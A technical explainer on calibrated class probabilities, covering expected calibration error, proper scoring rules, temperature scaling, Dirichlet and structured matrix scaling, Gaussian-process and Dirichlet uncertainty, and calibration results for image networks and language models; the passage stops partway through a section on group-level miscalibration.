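# Dirichlet and Gaussian-process classifiers for calibrated class probabilities

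## What does it mean for a classifier's probabilities to be trustworthy?

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as an email, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam". It is calibrated when these probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the emails given a 70% chance of being spam, about 70% are spam. Most classifiers of images and text are now deep neural networks, and many of them are badly calibrated. Engineers can correct a network after training it, or they can build the classifier from probability distributions that include a measure of their own uncertainty, mainly Gaussian processes and Dirichlet distributions.

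The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. A single dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain, so judging calibration requires many forecasts. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, a rate of 53%, so these forecasts were a little low.

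Calibrated probabilities are useful for making decisions. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, the best rule for a calibrated classifier is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If that ratio changes, the user can calculate a new threshold without changing the classifier. With uncalibrated scores, the user has to search for a new threshold each time.

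### The top class and the whole vector

With more than two classes, the word "calibrated" covers several requirements of different strength. The weakest concerns only the top class, meaning the class with the highest probability, and that highest probability is the classifier's confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as follows, where Y is the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and P̂ the confidence:

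P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

A classifier is fully calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the probability vector s = (s₁, …, s_K), a share s₁ belongs to class 1, a share s₂ to class 2, and so on. An intermediate version, classwise calibration, checks each class separately and ignores the rest of the vector.

A classifier can be calibrated for its top class and still give misleading probabilities for the others. Suppose a classifier of skin lesions gives each of 100 patients a probability of 0.6 for benign, 0.3 for tumour A and 0.1 for tumour B. Sixty lesions turn out benign, ten are tumour A and thirty are tumour B. The top class is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who relies on the 10% for tumour B will underestimate the risk by a factor of three. Most published figures measure only top-class calibration, and Silva Filho and colleagues complain that later authors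 have not always noticed how weak a requirement it is.

A reliability diagram shows how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The analyst sorts predictions by confidence into bins, say ten intervals of width 0.1, and plots one point per bin, with the mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct predictions on the vertical. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. If the analyst plots each point at the middle of its bin instead of at the mean confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model can appear to be off the diagonal by up to half a bin's width. The points also don't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may be based on only five cases. A histogram of the confidences next to the diagram shows these counts.

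### Expected calibration error and its flaws

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. Let n be the number of predictions and B₁, …, B_M the bins. Write acc(Bₘ) for the share of correct predictions in bin m and conf(Bₘ) for the mean confidence there. Then

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.95, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 with confidence 0.65, of which 24 (60%) are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, an average gap of eight percentage points.

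The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If 30 of the 40 less confident predictions in the example were right instead, the classifier would be overconfident by 0.10 in one bin and underconfident by 0.10 in the other, and its ECE would be 0.10. With the two bins merged, the mean confidence would be 0.83 and the accuracy 0.81, so the ECE would be only 0.02 because the errors partly cancel. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE instead. Each holds so few predictions that chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, and these gaps can't cancel because the formula takes their absolute values.

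A worse flaw is that a useless classifier can have a perfect ECE. If 10% of patients have a disease, a program that ignores the patient and always returns a 10% chance of disease is calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor tell who is ill. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives this trivial solution as the reason ECE cannot serve as a training objective. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a language model's ECE also goes toward zero if every answer is given the model's overall accuracy as its confidence.

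### Proper scoring rules

Proper scoring rules close this loophole. They assign a penalty to each prediction, without bins, and the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. A rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The two most widely used strictly proper rules are log loss and the Brier score. Log loss is −log s_y, where s_y is the predicted probability of the true class. The Brier score is Σₖ (sₖ − yₖ)², where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. With two classes, many authors count only one of the two equal terms, which halves the score.

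A line of algebra shows why the Brier score is proper. If an event has true probability q and the forecast is s, the expected squared error is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when s = q. Log loss has the same property, but it grows without limit as the probability assigned to the true class approaches zero, so a handful of confident errors can dominate the average.

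The mean Brier score and mean log loss over a test set each split into two parts. Calibration loss is the distance between the predictions and the actual class frequencies among cases with the same prediction. Refinement loss is the remaining loss, which comes from giving the same prediction to cases that belong to different classes. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten cases and three classes. Four cases receive the prediction (0.9, 0.1, 0.0), but their actual class frequencies are (0.75, 0.25, 0). The other six receive (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), but one belongs to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3. The mean Brier score of 0.71 splits into a calibration loss of 0.19 and a refinement loss of 0.52, and the mean log loss of 1.12 splits into 0.29 and 0.83.

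Replacing each vector with the actual class frequencies among the cases that received it removes the 0.19 and leaves the 0.52 unchanged. Because the example is artificial, we also know that the best possible model would score 0.45. It could not score lower because the inputs do not fully determine the class. The remaining 0.07 of refinement loss arises because the classifier gives six cases the same vector although their inputs differ in informative ways. A better model could remove this loss, but a correction that acts only on the finished probabilities cannot.

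The Brier score shows the weakness of the program that gives every patient a 10% probability of disease. The program has no calibration loss, but its refinement loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is its entire Brier score (one term). A test that gives every ill patient a probability of 0.8 and every healthy one 0.1 has a worse ECE, 0.11 rather than zero, but a better Brier score, 0.013.

### Logits, softmax and the overconfidence of 2017

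A neural network does not compute probabilities directly. Its last layer yields one unbounded number per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and the softmax function converts them:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax turns logits of (2, 1, 0) into probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the softmax fraction. Doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top probability to about 0.87. A network can therefore predict the right class with the wrong confidence if the scale of its logits is off. Temperature scaling changes only this scale, by dividing all logits by one fitted number.

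Ordinary training tends to inflate a classifier's confidence. Training usually minimizes log loss on labelled examples, and once a network classifies nearly all of them correctly, the loss can fall further only through larger logits and higher confidence. Guo and colleagues gave this diagnosis in 2017, and it surprised them because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems.

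Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer LeNet, a design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on images in 100 classes. The LeNet's mean confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy. They then varied depth at a fixed width and width at a fixed depth. Larger networks made fewer errors but had a higher ECE. Weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also went with worse calibration. Late in the training of a 110-layer network, log loss on the test images got worse while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved a cause, and the pattern they described applies to the networks and training recipes of that period.

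### How well calibrated are current models?

Some newer image classifiers are underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. The more accurate network is again worse calibrated, but this time because it is underconfident, as are BEiT and EVA.

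On ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs on which every network is less accurate, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. New data usually raise confidence relative to accuracy, which brings the two closer together when a network is underconfident, as the newer ones are. Their lower ECE is therefore partly the result of two errors cancelling. The pattern did not hold for medical images. After fine-tuning on four sets of them, convolutional networks, old and new, were better calibrated than transformers, and on corrupted skin images ECE again rose with the error rate. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but pretraining data, image augmentation and regularisation are all candidates.

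For a language model, we first have to decide what to measure as its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words), the confidence it states in its text, and behaviour such as hedging or refusal. The token probabilities can be trustworthy when the stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

Base models, which have been trained only to predict the next token, have well-calibrated token probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, used a second model to group them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. The proposed explanation is that pretraining minimizes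 log loss. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, a simple downward adjustment would lower its loss, and pretraining should already have found it. This argument holds only if the model can predict, before it writes, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. Part of the argument has a proof, and the rest is conjecture with experimental support.

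Later training can worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration broke down after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, and also when a model reasoned step by step before answering. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The base versions had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, while the instruction-tuned versions, in their normal chat format, had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.42. In the worst case, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 49% to 58% but ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. However, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) added a Brier score to the reward in reinforcement learning, which improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy.

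Users mostly see a model's stated confidence, and how well that matches its accuracy depends heavily on the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found a mean stated confidence of 88% against 79% correct answers. This average combines overconfidence on hard tests with underconfidence on easy ones. One test gave the models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a set number of years. For a margin of one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, while the true figure, based on actuarial tables, was 9.6%.

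ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private four-choice questions to 15 models. A random guesser who always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Those same two leaders look very different on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of extremely hard expert questions. Scale Labs derives a calibration error for that test from stated confidence, as a root mean square. In the figures of February 2026, which the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces, the error was 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Calibration belongs to a model together with a set of questions, and a good figure on one set promises little about a harder one.

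The most extreme case comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it rated at least 50% likely to resolve. After an audit, 87 remained. The mean stated probability was 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine (10.3%). Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Solved problems still had higher stated probabilities than unsolved ones in about 71% of comparisons, so the probabilities helped to rank the problems. Some of the overconfidence may come from the study's design, because selecting problems with high estimates also selects for overestimates.

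These figures can't be ranked against each other because the studies binned predictions differently. Khaitan and colleagues used five bins, ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten of equal width, and Hekler and colleagues used fifteen with equal numbers of predictions. Developers also publish little to compare these figures with. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

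### Gaussian processes and Dirichlet distributions

So far each class has had one probability. Gaussian processes and Dirichlet distributions also place a distribution over the possible values of the logits or probabilities.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel define it. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, which usually shrinks as the inputs move apart. For example, suppose the function has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, and its value at input A has a correlation of 0.9 with its value at a nearby input B and 0.1 with its value at a distant input C. If an exact measurement shows that the value at A is 2, the value at B then has mean 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The value at C has mean 0.2 and variance 0.99,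 so it is almost as uncertain as before. Liu and colleagues call this increase in uncertainty away from the data distance awareness and argue that good uncertainty estimates require it. In a GP classifier, the function's values take the place of the logits.

The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over probability vectors π = (π₁, …, π_K). It has one positive concentration parameter αₖ per class, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms πₖ^(αₖ − 1). Its mean for class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* (2024) treats the parameters as pseudo-counts, as if αₖ cases of class k had already been observed. The larger α₀ is, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around its mean.

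Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(100,100,100) both have the mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Under Dir(1,1,1), every probability vector is equally plausible, including one that puts 98% on a single class, and the standard deviation of each class probability is 0.24. Under Dir(100,100,100), it is 0.03. One new case of class 1 adds one to α₁, which raises the expected probability of class 1 from 0.333 to 0.500 in the first distribution and from 0.333 to 0.336 in the second.

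A classifier's uncertainty can be epistemic, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, or aleatoric, which comes from randomness in the outcome and remains however much data arrive. Dir(1,1,1) describes a three-sided die that nobody has thrown, so its owner doesn't know whether it is fair. Dir(100,100,100) describes the die after hundreds of throws, when its owner knows that it is fair but still cannot predict the next throw.

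Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, can measure both parts of the uncertainty. The mean vector has an entropy of ln 3 = 1.099 in both cases, which is the total uncertainty about the next throw. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey, measures the aleatoric part as the expected entropy of the vectors drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. This is 0.833 for Dir(1,1,1) and 1.095 for Dir(100,100,100). The epistemic part is the difference from the total, 0.265 and 0.003 respectively.

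Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either, depending on the model and the input features. For example, noise that cannot be resolved from one blurred photograph may be resolved with a second camera's view. There is also no agreed measure of epistemic uncertainty. Variance is one candidate, but *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) objects that the uniform distribution, a plausible representation of complete ignorance, does not maximise it. With two classes, a uniform distribution over the probability of one class has a variance of 1/12, while a distribution with half its mass on 0 and half on 1 has a variance of 1/4.

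Calibration tests do not check epistemic uncertainty either. Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(100,100,100) both predict a probability of one third for each class, so they receive the same ECE, log loss and Brier score. A classifier can therefore be well calibrated on familiar inputs and still represent its epistemic uncertainty badly. Checking this requires other tests, such as whether epistemic uncertainty rises on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data.

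The name "Dirichlet" is used for three separate methods in this field. Dirichlet-based GP classification (GPD), from 2018, uses a Dirichlet model to convert class labels into regression targets and then fits Gaussian processes to them. Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects a trained classifier's probabilities by fitting a multinomial logistic regression to its log-probabilities. Its name comes from a model in which the probability vectors within each class follow a Dirichlet distribution. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a regularised form of matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix instead of dividing them by one number. Dirichlet calibration returns a single corrected probability vector, with no measure of epistemic uncertainty. Only the third method,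 the evidential network, predicts a Dirichlet distribution, and it outputs the concentration parameters in one pass. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) traces this approach to two independent 2018 papers, one by Sensoy and colleagues and one by Malinin and Gales.

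## What does temperature scaling fix, and what does it leave unfixed?

Temperature scaling corrects a finished classifier by dividing all its logits by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At temperature T = 1, logits of (4, 1, 0) are unchanged and give probabilities of about (0.94, 0.05, 0.02). At T = 2, the logits shrink to (2, 0.5, 0) and give probabilities of about (0.74, 0.16, 0.10). At T = 0.5, the top probability rises to 0.997. A temperature above 1 therefore corrects overconfidence, and a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence, such as that of ConvNeXt on ImageNet.

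The correction also works when only the probabilities are available, as with decision trees and other models that have no logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling to sum to one has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. For T = 2, this means taking square roots. The roots of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 are 0.968, 0.216 and 0.131, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 again.

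Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017 and knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it back to the statistician David Cox, who used the same formula in 1958 to test two-class forecasts. He estimated the multiplier 1/T from the data and checked whether it differed from 1. A multiplier above 1 meant that the forecasts followed the right pattern but varied too little, and one below 1 meant they varied too much. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

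### Fitting the temperature

The engineer chooses T on a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples held out from training, by minimizing log loss. The mathematics is simpler with the inverse temperature β = 1/T. For an example with logits z and true class y, the log loss is

log Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ) − βz_y.

The derivative of this expression with respect to β is the expected logit minus the logit of the true class, where the expectation weights each class's logit by its probability at that temperature. The second derivative is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so the average loss over the calibration set is convex in β, and any local minimum is a global minimum. At the temperature that minimizes this loss, the average logit of the true class equals the average expected logit.

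Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 held-out images the logits 4, 1 and 0, though which class gets which logit varies. The class with logit 4 is correct for 74 images, the class with logit 1 for 16, and the class with logit 0 for 10, so the true class has an average logit of 3.12. Log loss is lowest at the temperature T where the expected logit under the predicted probabilities equals this average. The expected logit is 3.79 at T = 1 and 3.11 at T = 2, so the best temperature is just under 2, which lowers log loss from 0.95 to 0.75.

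Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimiser, a fraction of a second, to fit the temperature. But Berta and colleagues found that the original public code sometimes failed to converge. In their benchmark of multi-class problems, that code raised log loss by 0.0278 on average, while a sound implementation of the same formula lowered it by 0.0148. The original code has since been fixed.

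If the classifier makes no errors on the calibration set, the optimal temperature is T = 0, where the top class always gets a probability of 1. In the example, if the top class is correct for all 100 images, the true class has an average logit of 4. The expected logit stays below 4 at every temperature above zero, so the loss keeps falling as T shrinks. Mattei and Loureiro note that T = 0 is the right answer if the input determines the class and the model has learned how. More often, the calibration set is too small. A classifier with 98% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 examples, and temperature scaling would then make it more overconfident. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, but this leaves underconfidence uncorrected. Another is a form of Laplace smoothing, which keeps the fitted probabilities away from 0 and 1.

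The temperature can also be chosen so that the mean confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy, as Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) do in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*. In the example above, the top probability must then be 0.74, which again gives a T just under 2. Matching confidence to accuracy is clearly better than minimizing log loss on artificial problems that they constructed, but the two criteria gave similar results on eight combinations of image network and dataset. For a VGG19 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, log loss gave a temperature of 2.14 and matching gave 2.28. The ECE fell from 0.199 to 0.053 with log loss and to 0.048 with matching.

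### Entropy, ranking and the predicted class

Raising the temperature always makes a prediction more uncertain, unless all its logits are equal. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof for entropy H, whose derivative in β is

dH/dβ = −β × Var(z),

with the variance again taken under the probabilities at that temperature. Because the variance is positive, entropy falls as β rises and therefore grows with T. For the logits (4, 1, 0) it goes from 0.27 at T = 1 to 0.75 at T = 2, out of a maximum of ln 3 = 1.10. The result does not depend on the choice of entropy as the measure. At a higher temperature the top class has a smaller share of the probability, as do the top two classes together, the top three, and so on. Mathematicians call this ordering majorisation, and most other measures of spread follow it.

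Among all probability vectors with a given entropy, temperature scaling also produces the one closest to the original prediction by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For example, a temperature of about 2.7 turns (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) into (0.62, 0.26, 0.12), which has an entropy of 0.9.

These guarantees hold for one input at a time. Even when every prediction becomes more spread out, the average shares of the classes over a dataset can become less even. The guarantees also don't apply to whole texts from a language model, which applies the temperature separately at each token.

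Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which keeps them in order, so the predicted class and the accuracy never change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction has this property. A general linear correction replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix and b a vector. At z = 0 all classes tie, and they must still tie after the correction, so all entries of b must be equal. Checking a few other simple vectors shows that W must be a multiple of the identity matrix plus a term that adds the same amount to every logit. The softmax cancels that amount and b, which leaves only a temperature. By contrast, halving only the class 1 logit turns (2, 1.5, 0) into (1, 1.5, 0) and changes the prediction to class 2. A more flexible correction that preserves accuracy must therefore be nonlinear. One such design uses a second neural network to choose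 a temperature for each input.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of inputs by confidence. For example, logits of (5, 4, −5) give a top probability of 0.73 and logits of (1.8, 0, 0) give 0.75, but at T = 4 the figures are 0.54 and 0.44, which reverses the order. This cannot happen with two classes, because the new probability is a strictly increasing function of the old one. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use this fact to explain why any reduction in log loss from two-class temperature scaling comes entirely from calibration loss. Inputs with different probabilities before scaling still have different ones afterwards, so refinement loss stays the same.

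### The results of 2017

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering images and text. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.013 and log loss from 1.50 to 1.04. For a 161-layer DenseNet on ImageNet, the ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but log loss only from 0.93 to 0.89. Text classifiers improved less consistently. The ECE fell from 0.080 to 0.041 on a collection of newsgroup posts but rose slightly on Reuters news articles, where it was already below 0.01.

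Guo and colleagues also tried corrections with a separate multiplier for each class. The multipliers came out nearly equal, so the result was almost the same as with one temperature. They concluded that the miscalibration of these networks is essentially low-dimensional, meaning that the logits have the right pattern but the wrong scale. This conclusion is limited because the study used top-class ECE as its main measure and assumed that the calibration and test data come from the same distribution.

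### From one parameter to a full matrix

More flexible corrections existed long before 2017. Platt scaling, from 1999, handles two-class problems by multiplying the logit by one fitted number and adding another, so it has one more parameter than temperature scaling. Isotonic regression, from 2002, fits a rising step function from old probabilities to new ones, without assuming a formula for the relationship. For more than two classes, the user fits one such function per class, each against all the others, and rescales the results to sum to one. Guo and colleagues introduced vector scaling, which has a separate multiplier and constant for each class, and matrix scaling, in which every logit can affect every class. Dirichlet calibration has the same form as matrix scaling but uses log-probabilities instead of logits.

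| Method | Input to the softmax | Parameters for K classes | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z/T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | vₖzₖ + bₖ for each class k | 2K | 20 | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | Wz + b | K² + K | 110 | 10,100 |
| Dirichlet calibration | W log p + b | K² + K | 110 | 10,100 |

Berta and colleagues show what the extra parameters can do using an idealised two-class problem, in which the logits follow a normal distribution within each class. Suppose the classes are equally common, and the logits have a mean of 2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones, with a variance of 8 in both. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of a positive case are half the logit, so a temperature of 2 calibrates the model perfectly. If only one case in ten is positive, the log-odds are half the logit minus ln 9 (about 2.2). Platt scaling can supply this constant, unlike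 temperature scaling. If the two variances differ, the formula also contains the square of the logit, which Platt scaling cannot supply.

Berta and colleagues tried such a quadratic correction on 104 two-class datasets. It lowered log loss by 0.0181 on average, compared with 0.0154 for a multiplier with a constant and 0.0142 for a multiplier alone. Temperature scaling with Laplace smoothing lowered it by 0.0167, so an implementation detail mattered more than the added constant. The full quadratic correction for K classes would need K³ + K² + K parameters, over a million for 100 classes, and they did not try it.

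Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, derived Dirichlet calibration from a similar argument. They assume that the probability vectors p a classifier gives to cases of class j follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₁, …, α_K specific to that class. The log density is then the sum of the terms (αᵢ − 1) log pᵢ plus a constant, and Bayes' rule adds the log of class j's frequency. Each class's score is therefore a linear function of the log-probabilities, and a softmax turns the scores into calibrated probabilities. The values αᵢ − 1 fill row j of the matrix W, and the constant terms for each class form the vector b. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W is the identity matrix divided by T and b is zero.

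The Dirichlet assumption motivates the formula, but fitting it by logistic regression does not require the assumption. The off-diagonal entries of W can correct confusions between particular classes. On house-number images, one such entry raised the probability of the digit 2 whenever 8 had a high probability, and the corrected network mistook a 2 for an 8 in 26 fewer cases.

Kull and colleagues also showed that temperature scaling can leave individual classes miscalibrated. They applied it to a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Afterwards, a statistical test at the 1% level no longer rejected top-class calibration, but the corresponding test rejected classwise calibration (p < 0.0001). In every bin, the predicted probability was too high for one class and too low for another. A single temperature cannot fix this because a network that favours some classes over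 others needs a different correction for each class.

Across 21 small datasets and 11 kinds of classifier, most of them not neural networks, Dirichlet calibration had the best average rank for log loss among seven options. Its average rank was 2.25, compared with 4.61 for temperature scaling and 5.54 for no correction. As expected, naive Bayes benefited most, because its errors are not mainly errors of scale.

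### Overfitting and structured matrix scaling

A full matrix can fit the noise in a small calibration set. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 calibration images. Matrix scaling raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255 and its error rate from 28% to 39%. On ImageNet, where the matrix has a million entries, the fit did not converge. Guo and colleagues concluded that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, even with regularisation (a penalty on large parameters).

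Kull and colleagues disputed this. They left the diagonal of the matrix free and penalized the other entries and the constants, choosing the strength of each penalty by cross-validation. On the same kind of ResNet, Dirichlet calibration then lowered log loss from 1.694 to 1.096, almost the same as temperature scaling at 1.092. Matrix scaling with this penalty reached 1.074. It no longer failed badly, but its 10,100 parameters lowered log loss by only 0.018 more than temperature scaling's single parameter.

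Structured matrix scaling, the method of Berta and colleagues, builds the fallback to temperature scaling into the formula. It first fits a temperature, which brings the logits of confident and cautious models to a common scale. It then multiplies the rescaled logits by a matrix that starts as the identity. The fitted parameters are departures from the identity: a vector v on the diagonal, a matrix M off the diagonal and a vector b of constants. With n calibration examples, the default penalty is

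(K/n)‖b‖² + (K/n)‖v‖² + (K(K − 1)/n)‖M‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. For 10 classes and 5,000 examples, the weight is 0.002 on the diagonal and 0.018 off it. For 100 classes it is 0.02 and 1.98, so the entries that link different classes stay near zero unless the data strongly support them. With few data or many classes the method therefore behaves like temperature scaling, and with more data it approaches a full matrix. Kull and colleagues had scaled their penalty in the opposite way, dividing it by the number of entries in the group. When Berta and colleagues searched over both options, weights that grow with the group worked better. They tuned the weights on 33 datasets and found no advantage over the plain defaults on the other 32, so they kept the defaults.

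Their main experiment used stored predictions from seven models on 65 multi-class datasets of tabular data (rows and columns). The models were logistic regression, random forests, three kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks. Each dataset had three test sets, giving 7 × 65 × 3 = 1,365 cases. The table gives the mean change in each score after correction, so negative numbers are improvements.

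| Method | Change in log loss | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0053 | −0.0032 |
| Vector scaling, structured penalty | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0089 | −0.0023 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |

Adding parameters worsened log loss without a penalty but improved it with the structured penalty. Isotonic regression had the worst log loss, because its step function can assign zero probability to a class that then occurs, but its Brier score was about as good as temperature scaling's.

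An average doesn't show how often a method helps, so Berta and colleagues also ranked the methods on each dataset. Structured matrix scaling was significantly better than every alternative. Temperature scaling had a respectable mean but was not significantly better than leaving the model unchanged, which suggests that large gains on some datasets drive its average. Five of the seven models are not neural networks, and their errors may not have the simple form that Guo and colleagues saw in image classifiers.

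The comparison is less fair to Dirichlet calibration. Its inventors recommend searching for the best penalty on every dataset, but the method was so slow that Berta and colleagues fixed the penalty at a default value. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Dirichlet calibration with this fixed penalty raised log loss by 0.400, although Kull and colleagues had lowered it by about 0.6 with a tuned penalty. The result is evidence that structured matrix scaling has the practical advantage of working without tuning, but it is much weaker evidence against the Dirichlet formula. Structured matrix scaling was also about 70 times faster to fit.

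On deep image networks, matrix and vector scaling with a structured penalty often improve only slightly on temperature scaling. For the same ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered log loss by 0.602 and structured matrix scaling by 0.608. For three other modern networks, the additional gain was between 0.009 and 0.027. Matrix scaling without a penalty raised log loss by more than 25 on all four. On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues considered a full matrix too large to fit and tested only temperature and vector scaling. Vector scaling with the structured penalty improved on temperature scaling by 0.002 for both a DenseNet and a ResNet. Without a penalty, it did worse than temperature scaling on both.

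The exception is LeNet, the small network from 1998. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered its log loss by 0.134 and structured matrix scaling by 0.273, about twice as much. Measurements by Kull and colleagues suggest that this is because LeNet's errors differ from class to class, while those of the 110-layer ResNet are mostly errors of scale. They added up the calibration gaps of all 100 classes. LeNet's total was 0.473 before correction, 0.385 after temperature scaling and 0.203 after vector scaling. The ResNet's total was 0.416 before correction, 0.201 after temperature scaling and 0.194 after vector scaling.

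Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling over matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration for very accurate classifiers, because it cannot reduce their accuracy. This fits the image results, where a more flexible calibration map can add little. Structured matrix scaling performs better in the benchmark for tabular data and for classifiers visibly biased towards some classes.

### Groups and ambiguous labels

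Temperature scaling fits one temperature to the whole calibration set, so errors in different groups can cancel. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of scans, all with a confidence of 0.8. The classifier is right on 90% of the scans from the first hospital and 70% of those from the second. Pooled accuracy is 80%, which matches the confidence, so temperature scaling leaves the confidence unchanged even though it is off by ten percentage points at each hospital.

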